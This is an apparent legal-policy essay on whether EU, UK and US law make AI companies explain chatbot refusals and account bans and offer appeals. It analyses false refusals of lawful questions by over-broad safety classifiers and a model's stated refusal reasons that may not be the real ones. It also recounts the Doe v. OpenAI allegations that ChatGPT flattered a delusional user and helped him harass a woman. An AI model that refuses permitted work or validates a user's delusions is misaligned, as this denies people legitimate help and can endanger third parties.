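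The subscriber could reply that OpenAI runs a platform and has terminated an account that gave access to it, whatever the reason for the ban. Article 20 covers account terminations. OpenAI could answer that the GPT store is a minor feature that cannot work without ChatGPT, and the DSA excludes such features. The text supports either argument, so the scope of the duty is much less certain than supporters of legislation would like.

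### Whether refusing to write something is a restriction

Suppose a toxicologist in Vienna asks ChatGPT a lawful question about a poison and it refuses to answer. If ChatGPT is a host, the toxicologist could try to argue that the refusal falls under one of two items in Article 17's list of restrictions.

One item covers restrictions on the visibility of information the user provided, such as removing or demoting a post. It fits this case badly because the toxicologist's question is still in the chat history, where nobody else was going to see it. The missing answer is not information the toxicologist provided.

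The other item is the "suspension or termination of the provision of the service in whole or in part". A company that blocks a prompt has arguably withdrawn part of its service because of what the user typed. The argument is more persuasive for Anthropic's fallback from Fable 5, because the fallback lasts beyond the single request. OpenAI interprets the phrase broadly in one respect, since its 2025 report counts even warnings as suspensions. But OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists moderation measures ranging from terminated accounts to blocked search results, and neither that list nor the company's current enforcement policy includes refusals by the model.

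The toxicologist would also have to show that OpenAI acted because the question was illegal or broke its terms, and many refusals happen for other reasons. When a deliberately broad classifier stops a permitted question, the company can say it never found the question incompatible with its terms. It can say the same when a model declines because of its training and nobody has judged the request. Article 17 is therefore a poor remedy for false refusals, even though the users affected have done nothing wrong.

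A court would probably apply Article 17 to bans and lasting restrictions but not to single refusals, partly because of the number of statements that covering refusals would require. If the article covered refusals, the toxicologist would be entitled to a statement of the facts, the relevant term and the available appeals each time a chatbot declined to answer. If ChatGPT were also a platform, OpenAI would have to send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

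Other parts of the DSA give some protection against bad refusals. Article 14 requires a company to describe in its terms any restrictions on what users submit and the tools it uses to enforce them. The hidden downgrades that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 would be hard to reconcile with this rule unless the terms mentioned them. From January 2027 OpenAI must also assess risks to fundamental rights, which include the freedom to receive information, and excessive refusal could count as such a risk. But OpenAI must also reduce harm to minors and the spread of illegal content, and refusing more is an easy way to do that.

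### Reasons through data protection law

European users have another route to an explanation, which does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a host, a platform or a search engine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a company processes information about an identifiable person. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

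In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides what the person may see.

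That last arrangement could be useful to AI companies. A safety team may have good reasons not to tell a banned user how its classifiers work, but those reasons are weaker against telling a judge. A court could handle details of a safety system as it would a trade secret, although the Court of Justice was not considering security measures.

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court issued two rulings, applying both the DSA and the GDPR, on the social network X's restriction of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher. Mekić had criticized an EU proposal against online child sexual abuse in a post that X's automated system wrongly classified as prohibited material. X made his account harder to find in searches without telling him, a practice known as shadowbanning.

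In the contract case, the court held that X had failed to provide the service Mekić paid for, and that a term allowing it to restrict access as it pleased was unfair to consumers. The court also found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA by not giving him a proper statement of reasons, and Article 12 by answering his inquiries with uninformative automated messages. He recovered a trivial sum. In the data protection case, the court found that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected him, partly because he used the account for work, and it ordered X to explain the decision.

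The Mekić rulings are the nearest European precedent for a banned ChatGPT user. The GDPR ruling is the more useful of the two because the user would not have to prove that ChatGPT is a host. A complete ban is also harsher than a shadowban. A programmer who loses a tool they use every day could argue that the effect is significant. A casual user would find this harder, although the €10 phone contract shows that the sum involved need not be large.

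The main obstacle is that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In its 2024 DSA report, OpenAI wrote that it typically identified the violations behind account terminations through manual review, and that a human agent reviewed appeals. But it also described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings, and it listed possible termination for repeated misuse under the heading of automated action. A reviewer who merely approves whatever the software recommends would probably not be enough to avoid Article 22, since the Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that an automated score can itself be the decision when others draw strongly on it. Banned users who lost appeals within a minute cannot easily tell which description fits their cases, because OpenAI has the evidence.

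Under the GDPR, a company can avoid the duty to explain its automated decisions by adding serious human review. That is tolerable if the reviewer corrects mistakes, but the user may still never learn the reason. Article 17 of the DSA, however, requires a host to give a statement of reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision.

A single refusal will rarely affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. It might apply if a low trust rating on an Anthropic account repeatedly blocked a security researcher's work. The researcher could then ask how Anthropic reached the rating and demand that it correct inaccurate data. Data protection law may already provide much of the remedy that the German equality cases only suggest.

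### The digital omnibus and British law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in a package called the digital omnibus. Under its draft of Article 22, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A separate change would make it easier to reject access requests made for purposes other than data protection, and a company might cite it against someone who requested their data to recover an account. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, and they would not settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service.

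British users cannot rely on the DSA. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services on which users share content with one another, so it applies to only some chatbots. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Such duties mostly give companies reasons to block more. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* accordingly describes measures to detect and remove terrorism content, child sexual exploitation and other illegal material. The 2023 Act requires some services to accept complaints from people they have suspended over supposedly illegal content, but that does not help someone whose lawful question a model declines to answer.

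The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more relevant to a banned user in Britain. It relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, giving companies more freedom to automate significant decisions. In return, they must tell people about those decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A British programmer banned from ChatGPT by software alone could invoke these safeguards if losing the account was significant enough, without having to show that OpenAI was a platform or a search engine.

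## The objection that forced explanations violate companies' free speech

If an American legislature copied Europe's duty to give reasons, AI companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A newspaper may reject a letter without explanation, and a law requiring a reason for every rejection would interfere with its editing, even if it could still reject any letter. AI companies could argue that their behavior rules express the same kind of editorial judgment, so having to justify each decision would burden their speech.

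Such a law would make a company write something it would rather not. It would also make each refusal or ban more expensive, so the company could stop making some of them. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who filed a Supreme Court brief against duties of this kind, worries that editors who must defend their decisions will choose the ones that are easiest to defend, and that officials will use the duty to punish choices they dislike. AI companies have already faced similar pressure from officials. In July 2025, after several chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, Missouri's attorney general demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain the answers. A duty owed only to the affected user would be harder for officials to use this way, but the two American states that have tried to impose one both let their attorneys general enforce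 it.

### What Texas and Florida require

In 2021, Texas passed House Bill 20 (HB 20) and Florida passed Senate Bill 7072 (SB 7072). Supporters wanted to stop large platforms from silencing conservatives, and the most controversial parts of both laws restrict which posts or users a platform may remove. Both laws also impose procedural duties much like those in the DSA.

In Texas, a platform that removes a post for breaking its rules must tell the user at the time, give the reason and allow an appeal. It has 14 days, not counting weekends, to decide the appeal, and it must explain any reversal. It must also publish its rules and report regularly on how it enforces them. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued Texas on behalf of members such as Facebook and YouTube. Their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*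 (2025) challenges the complaint and appeal rules but not the duties to publish rules and reports.

Florida demands more detail but gives users no right of appeal. Judge Kevin Newsom (2022) writes in *NetChoice, LLC v. Attorney General, State of Florida* that a platform must publish its standards with detailed definitions, apply them consistently and tell users about changes in advance. It may not change its rules more than once every 30 days. If it bans a user, it must let them retrieve their data for at least 60 days. It must send a written notice within seven days of every removal, ban or hidden demotion, with a "thorough rationale" and a precise account of how it learned of the offending content. Users can sue for up to $100,000 in statutory damages per claim.

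HB 20 covers services on which people mainly communicate with other users, so it would not apply to an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT. Florida's definition is much wider, including any large "information service" or "access software provider" that gives many people access to a server. Newsom thought it might cover Wikipedia and the craft marketplace Etsy. Read literally, it would also cover ChatGPT. If Florida could enforce its explanation duty, a Floridian whom OpenAI banned might therefore be entitled to a thorough rationale. The duty concerns bans and the treatment of content that users post, so it would not apply when the model declined a user's request.

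### The test for compelled facts

Both federal appeals courts that reviewed these laws tested the explanation duties under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services.

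Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, which in that case was preventing deception, and must not be so burdensome that it chills protected speech. This test is far easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which courts usually apply when a law dictates what someone must say. Strict scrutiny requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

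A notice that OpenAI closed an account over three requests for malware looks factual, but a notice that a user broke a rule against hateful content is partly a judgment. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it held that the state probably could not make social networks report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force them to take positions on controversial subjects. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a company only to name the rule it applied, not to define disputed terms.

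In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit accepted that Florida could probably require platforms to publish their standards and give notice of changes, but it rejected the duty to explain each moderation decision. Large platforms make millions of these decisions a day. The judges thought platforms would be discouraged from moderating at all if they had to justify every decision and faced heavy damages whenever a court found an explanation inadequate.

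Four months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, disagreed. It held that the platforms' moderation was not speech. Even if it was, the judges saw no undue burden, because the platforms already ran complaint and appeal systems and needed only to "scale up" these. The best evidence against this was that YouTube had removed 1.16 billion comments in three months of 2021 without offering any appeals. The court considered that too small a part of the law's scope to justify blocking the law in advance.

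The Fifth Circuit's argument makes it legally risky for a company to offer appeals voluntarily, because doing so is evidence that mandatory appeals would not be burdensome. The argument supports requiring appeals for bans much more strongly than for refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept appeals against bans, so a law could require them to expand that process, but for refusals they offer little more than a feedback button.

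The two courts reasoned differently, but both may have reached the right result on the explanation duties. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), a free speech organization at Columbia University, told the Supreme Court that Florida's explanation duty was unconstitutional and that Texas's was constitutional. Texas's law requires a platform to give its reason and gives it a chance to correct itself, whereas Florida's requires a thorough account and lets users sue if they do not get one. An AI statute modeled on Texas's would have a better chance of being upheld, at least for bans.

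### What *Moody* left undecided

In July 2024, the US Supreme Court set aside both appeals courts' decisions in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The associations had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a provision as a whole. To win, they had to show that the provision's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and neither appeals court had examined the full range of services the laws covered. The lower courts must now ask, for each service, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression.

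The majority nevertheless gave firm guidance on the other half of the laws. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their standards to their main feeds, and that Texas may not override those choices to get a different balance of views. She said much less about explanations. Just Security, a law and policy publication, interprets the opinion as more deferential to legislators on disclosure if they ask for facts and do not impose an undue burden.

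Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, doubted that disclosing the basis for an automated removal would chill YouTube's speech. He also pointed out that platforms were already giving similar explanations in Europe under the DSA, apparently without an undue burden on their speech there. This is evidence against the claim that individual explanations are impossible at scale. But the DSA does not ask for a "thorough rationale", and nobody had shown whether the duty to explain removals was leading platforms to remove less.

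The Florida case returned to Judge Robert Hinkle, who refused on June 18, 2026 to decide it without a trial. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the provisions that the Eleventh Circuit had faulted, including the explanation duty, are unconstitutional in a substantial number of applications. But Hinkle found that factual disputes about the law's wider reach still prevented a ruling for the associations. Both sides were still observing the injunction that blocks those provisions.

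Hinkle was especially critical of the duty to apply standards consistently. He thought it was probably too vague, because people disagree about which cases are alike, and that a platform should not face severe penalties whenever a jury finds two decisions inconsistent. His criticism is a problem for anyone who wants to apply public-law duties to companies, because treating like cases alike is a basic demand of fair government. The problem would be worse for chatbots, because a language model usually generates its answers with some randomness and may refuse a question in one conversation but answer it in the next.

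Atkins (2026), in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial*, reported that Hinkle would hear the case in September without a jury. The trial was scheduled for September 8, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*. It is unclear whether it took place then, and NetChoice's timeline of the case has no entry after June.

In Texas, the Fifth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in November 2024 and told it to find out how the platforms' software and reviewers work and how much the explanation duty would burden different services. The associations filed a new complaint and a brief on the law's scope in August 2025, and CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* lists no later events. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* says the case was ongoing at the end of November 2025. Five years after Texas and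 Florida passed their laws, neither case is known to have produced a final answer on whether a state may require a platform to explain a removal.

A law can survive constitutional scrutiny. On October 14, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a separate ban on social media accounts for children under 14, finding that the law was probably content-neutral, according to an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center (2026). Legislators who required companies to explain why they ban users from chatbots, whatever the users' politics, would at least avoid the hostility to particular viewpoints that Hinkle found behind SB 7072.

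### Whether a refusal is the company's speech

*Moody* concerned companies that arrange other people's posts. A chatbot's answers come from a model that the company itself trained, which in one respect strengthens its free speech claim. If Anthropic's constitution resembles Facebook's Community Standards, a refusal that follows it looks like an editorial choice, and a law requiring Claude to answer would force Anthropic to produce speech it objects to. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) concludes that current doctrine protects AI-generated content and that courts could easily treat a duty to explain moderation as compelled speech. Mei considers this a failure of the doctrine because it gives companies a near veto over regulation.

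Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the *Moody* majority but wrote separately about automation. She reasoned that if people decide to exclude posts favoring a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model decide what that means, because perhaps no person has then made an expressive choice about which posts to remove.

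AI companies fall between Barrett's examples. Anthropic gives Claude a long, detailed statement of values, but the model applies it to conversations that nobody at the company foresaw. Hinkle's order favors the companies on this point. He rejected Florida's argument that automation removes constitutional protection, because people set the platforms' standards and build the algorithms around them. But he added that how a platform uses the technology could affect how much regulation it must accept.

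False refusals are harder to defend as expression. When a safety classifier blocks a toxicologist's question that the company's policy allows, the refusal does not reflect the company's view of what the toxicologist should be able to read. The company chose a broad threshold and accepted the resulting mistakes, but that choice was a judgment about risk.

Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, considers a related argument that social media recommendation algorithms are not expressive because they only predict what users will engage with. Brown replies that a prediction can serve an expressive aim, so the important question is what a company is trying to predict and why. By that standard, a classifier that detects erotic chat might express a company's values, while one that detects attempts to copy its model mainly protects its business.

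A rule can reflect a company's values without conveying a message to anyone. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools that objected to the military's policy on gay service members wanted to keep its recruiters out of their usual interview rooms. The Supreme Court held that this conduct was not inherently expressive, because someone who saw recruiters interviewing elsewhere could not tell whether the school disapproved of the military or had run out of rooms. Similarly, a user whose request stops without explanation cannot tell whether the cause was a moral rule, a mistaken score or a technical fault. A company therefore has a weaker claim that its refusals express anything when it explains them less.

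The companies have a good reply based on *Hurley*, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court protected parade organizers' choice of marchers even though the parade had no single clear message. A company that selects what its model will discuss could claim the same protection. This reply is strongest when the model declines in words that reflect the company's published values, and weakest when a separate filter cuts off the answer.

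Claiming every output as speech would also create a legal risk for the companies. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. It concluded that Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content, therefore did not bar a suit against TikTok over a child's death. An AI company that called its model's answers its own expression would invite the same response.

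### The user as listener

The best-known American ruling on chatbots and free speech left open whether their output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son became absorbed in conversations with them and killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on either point.

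TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, argues that AI outputs are information, that Americans have a constitutional right to receive information, and that most proposed limits on chatbots would therefore fail. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that urged an immediate appeal in *Garcia*, puts more weight on the developers who shape a model's answers and the users who direct them. It therefore regards AI as another tool for human expression.

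A toxicologist who cannot get a lawful answer is worse off as a listener. That gives the toxicologist no constitutional claim against OpenAI, but it affects how a court should view an explanation law. TechFreedom objects to measures that keep answers from people, such as bans on AI companions for minors, whereas a law requiring reasons gives users more information. If the law made refusals so burdensome that a company answered more questions, listeners would benefit from the effect the Eleventh Circuit feared, though they would be harmed if the company disguised its refusals as vague answers to avoid explaining them. TechFreedom supported the platforms in *Moody*, so it would probably not accept this use of its argument.

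### Which duties would probably survive

Banning an account is less like editing than refusing a request is. When Facebook excludes someone, it changes what other people read, but a person banned from ChatGPT was mostly writing in private, so other users see no difference. The Supreme Court left open how the Texas and Florida laws apply to direct messages, which are more like a chatbot conversation than a news feed is. In Florida, the associations even exclude messaging and email from the narrower of their free speech claims. Closing a private account also resembles declining a loan, which few people would call an editorial judgment. Federal law has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s.

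The likely fate of each duty depends on which account of refusals a court adopts.

| Duty | If refusals are the company's speech | If the user's interest as a listener matters most | If guardrails convey no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish rules and announce changes | Probably valid, unless the company must define contested terms | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Tell users that software blocked or rerouted a request | Probably valid if a short automatic label is enough | Probably valid, since users learn that something is missing | Probably valid |
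| Give a reason and an internal appeal for a ban | Valid on the Fifth Circuit's reasoning; doubtful on the Eleventh's if the reason must be thorough | Probably valid | Probably valid, as for lenders |
| Give a reason for every refusal | Probably invalid | Uncertain, because companies might respond with vaguer answers | Possibly valid if the reason can be brief |

A court that adopted the view in the last column would still have to apply some First Amendment test, because the law would make a company write explanations even if its refusals were not speech. But the company could no longer argue that the duty chilled its editorial choices, which was the Eleventh Circuit's main concern. Its remaining objections would be about cost and accuracy.

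Appeals are safest from a free speech challenge when the company decides them under its own rules, as in Texas. If an outside body could order OpenAI to answer the toxicologist, the law would be compelling particular speech, and a court that regarded the answer as OpenAI's own would almost certainly object. An order to restore a banned account would be less intrusive, since OpenAI could still refuse the same requests.

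Explanations are especially hard to make accurate when the model itself refuses a request. *Zauderer* allows a state to require companies to disclose facts, and a company can state as fact that a named classifier blocked a request or that a reviewer closed an account under a certain rule. But a model's stated reason for refusing may not be the real one, so a law that required a reason could make the company present a guess to its users as fact.

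## The objection that procedural duties weaken safety policy

Critics of procedural duties make four claims: companies must change their rules faster than notice periods allow, explaining decisions can help people avoid detection or plan attacks, appeals let dangerous users regain access, and the threat of lawsuits makes companies prefer rules that are easy to defend in court. The claims concern different duties, so a legislature could accept one and reject the others.

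### Changing the rules in a hurry

Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for speed. On November 24 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Attackers were using tools designed for organizations to test their own defenses, which direct AI agents through a break-in (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little. Three weeks earlier the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

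The NCSC's findings also suggest that there are limits to what AI companies can achieve by reacting quickly. The agency linked the low cost of attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". No company can ban an attacker from an open model running on the attacker's own computer. Resellers of access to a company's models do need accounts, and one who loses an account may want another within hours. The agency added that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

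For attacks of this kind, companies mostly need better detection, because their published rules already forbid malware. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned after the US export controls, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic did not need a new rule to add this classifier. A duty to announce rule changes would not slow such a response unless legislators also applied it to every classifier adjustment.

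Some duties would cause delay. Under Florida's 30-day limit on rule changes, a company that had just updated its policy could not change it again until the next month, even to respond to an unforeseen danger. The Digital Services Act requires notice of significant changes but sets no waiting period. A company can also give long notice when a change is not urgent, as Anthropic did in October 2026 with five weeks' notice.

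For urgent changes, legislators could borrow from American administrative law. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. They can skip these steps for good cause, such as an emergency, and they often take comments afterward. An AI company could likewise apply a new restriction at once, then publish it within days and explain in general terms why it was urgent. Until then it could block requests but not punish anyone for making them, since losing an answer does a user little harm but it would be unfair to ban someone for something the company allowed last week.

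Haste is also a reason to review a restriction later. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of June 9, said the company had tuned its safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". It said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. The change shows how much broader an emergency setting can be than the one a company later chooses, although the removed blocks were not necessarily all mistakes, since a company may also decide to accept more risk.

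Bans on individuals raise the same problem of timing, but constitutional law allows a hearing to come after urgent action. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse wanted a hearing first. The US Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy dangerous food immediately, because the owner could sue afterward and recover its value if the food had been sound. The German stadium order likewise allows a club to hear a fan after the ban in justified cases. Due process therefore allows a company to suspend a suspected attacker within seconds, provided it hears the user soon afterward.

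### What a reason gives away

People who want to evade a safety system have to guess which part of their behavior attracted attention unless the company gives them a reason. If the reason identifies the signal, they can change only that. Someone who runs many accounts can also compare many explanations, so detailed reasons are more useful to an organized group than to an honest user who receives only one.

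The risk depends on how much the company discloses.

| What the company discloses | Value to a user banned by mistake | Value to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, such as the one against malware | High: the user knows what to answer | Low: the rules are public |
| The conversation or file at issue | High: the user can supply context | Moderate: it separates what the company noticed from what it missed |
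| The type of evidence, such as a link to a banned account | High: the user can dispute the link | Moderate, and greater for someone with many accounts |
| The exact signals and thresholds | Low for most people | High |

Companies can therefore withhold the most sensitive details and still tell most users enough to respond. OpenAI did this at least once, in August 2025, when it told a user that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Edelson PC filed in *Doe v. OpenAI*. That notice names a category, unlike the vague ban email of December 2025. The complaint notes that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed a classifier for such weapons, so the notice did reveal something, but anyone planning such an attack would already expect the company to be looking for it.

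The hardest cases involve linked accounts. Suppose OpenAI bans someone because its software has connected the account to a reseller. Explaining exactly how it made the connection would help the reseller hide future ones, but without any explanation, an innocent user wouldn't know what to deny. OpenAI could tell the user that it had found a link to a banned account and show the technical evidence only to an independent reviewer. The EU Court of Justice has approved a similar arrangement for trade secrets in automated decisions.

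British terrorism cases, however, revealed a limit of independent review. The government used secret evidence to justify control orders, which could confine a suspect at home for much of the day. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates could see and challenge that evidence, but after seeing it they generally could not discuss the case with the suspect. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the suspect must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. An independent reviewer at an AI company would face the same difficulty. The reviewer might see that two accounts had used the same computer, but only the user could explain that the computer belonged to a former housemate.

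Vetted access can also reduce the risk. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Once Anthropic knows who an applicant is, it can safely tell them more about why it blocked something, because they cannot so easily return under another name. Vetting also shifts the main dispute to whether an applicant should be admitted. But a toxicologist working alone may not belong to an eligible organization, and an applicant rejected without explanation has the same complaint as a banned user.

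### Bank accounts and no-fly lists

Banks have long had to close accounts without revealing what they know. Federal law forbids an American bank to tell a customer that it has reported their transactions to the government as suspicious. In Britain, bank staff can commit a crime by tipping off someone under investigation. This secrecy protects police inquiries, but it also makes it easy for a bank to treat every closure as confidential.

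A bank's real reason for closing an account can be unrelated to crime. In 2023 the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of the British politician Nigel Farage, and the BBC reported that he no longer had enough money there. Farage used data protection law to obtain the bank's internal file, which included a long discussion of his political views and a finding that they did not fit the bank's values. A law firm hired by the bank's owner later concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, but criticized how the bank had communicated it. Coutts could have given Farage its reasons at the start without harming any investigation.

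Britain has since narrowed the secrecy. For contracts made from April 28, 2026, payment providers must generally give customers 90 days' notice of a closure and an explanation specific enough to understand. Exceptions include suspected serious crime and cases where an explanation would be unlawful. It is too early to judge the results, because the rules cover only new contracts. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can award compensation. Because it can consider a bank's evidence in confidence, it can find that the bank acted unfairly even when the customer never learns everything the bank knew.

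The American no-fly list is a harsher example of what can happen when nobody gives reasons. In 2004 an FBI agent filling in a form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, put her on the list by mistake. He was supposed to mark the lists she should not be on, but he misread the instructions and did the opposite. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She sued, and the government resisted for years, partly by claiming state secrets. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. The next year a federal judge ordered the government to correct its records. Ibrahim could have pointed out the mistake almost immediately if someone had told her what was on the form.

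In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), thirteen US citizens and residents challenged the government's refusal to confirm or deny whether a person was on the No Fly List. Judge Anna Brown ruled that this violated due process, because people who did not know why they were listed could not correct errors. She suggested that officials could provide an unclassified summary or show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance. A few months later, the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It did not say whether it had ever listed them by mistake.

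Since 2015, the US government has told citizens and permanent residents who were denied boarding whether they are on the No Fly List. Those on it can request an unclassified summary of the reasons and respond in writing, but officials may withhold some or all of the reasons on security grounds. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld this procedure for four people who remained on the list, even though they had received only part of the government's evidence and no live hearing.

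These procedures gave people useful information without publishing intelligence files. They are imperfect, since the people under the most suspicion often get the least information. But AI companies would struggle to argue that a chatbot ban calls for more secrecy than a decision about who may board an airplane. They have a better argument about cost, because each review costs money and they may take action against far more people than the no-fly list affects.

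### Appeals from people who should stay banned

An attacker could use the outcomes of appeals to learn what the company does and doesn't allow, or could use an appeal to persuade a reviewer to restore access.

For refusals, appeals would add little to the first danger. A user can already reword a request and see within seconds whether it succeeds, while an appeal could take a day. For bans, an attacker must get an account banned before testing an appeal, and the company can limit appeals to one or two per account. Appeals reveal more if the reviewer explains in detail why one story failed and another succeeded, so a company could give fuller reasons for an initial ban than for rejecting an appeal.

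The second danger is more serious, because reviewers can restore dangerous users as well as keep harmless ones banned. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 banned users appeal, of whom 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who restores 60 percent of the harmless users and 2 percent of the dangerous ones lets back 540 harmless users and two dangerous ones. One policy cannot suit every ban, because most people would accept that result if the two were spammers, but few would if they were trying to build biological weapons.

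For the most serious categories, a company could require two reviewers to agree before restoring an account, or restore it with restrictions. Refusing all appeals would be harder to justify. These classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag people who study dangerous subjects for good reasons, and those people may have more to lose than other users.

### *Doe v. OpenAI*

The best-known case of a company restoring access for a user it had flagged as dangerous comes from a San Francisco lawsuit brought by a woman using the name Jane Doe. Much of what follows is based on her April 2026 complaint, which no court had tested when she filed it. She had not seen the user's chat logs and relied on material he had sent her, including correspondence with OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

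The user was Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. According to the complaint, months of heavy use of OpenAI's GPT-4o convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also used it to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

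On August 28, 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for mass-casualty weapons, and the company closed it. The user appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI rejected the appeal "after carefully reviewing" the account and told him it would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored the account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" his access.

Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team made that second decision, but the email the complaint quotes came from "The OpenAI team" and did not mention a person. The complaint also suggests that the reviewer overlooked conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knew of those titles from a screenshot the user sent her around September 25, four weeks after the reversal. Elsewhere, the complaint treats them as signs that he got worse after regaining access. The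 reviewer may never have had a chance to see them.

The next allegations are more damaging to OpenAI, if they are true. The user wrote to the company's safety team to demand compensation and the return of his paid subscription. He linked to one of the reports about Doe, which included her full name. OpenAI treated the matter as a login problem. In his next message he called it "a matter of life or death" and claimed to be writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them, and the company then restored his subscription.

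On November 13 Doe herself wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked the company to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information, but she heard nothing more. She alleges that over the following weeks he left voicemails threatening her and used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead, which he sent to her and her family.

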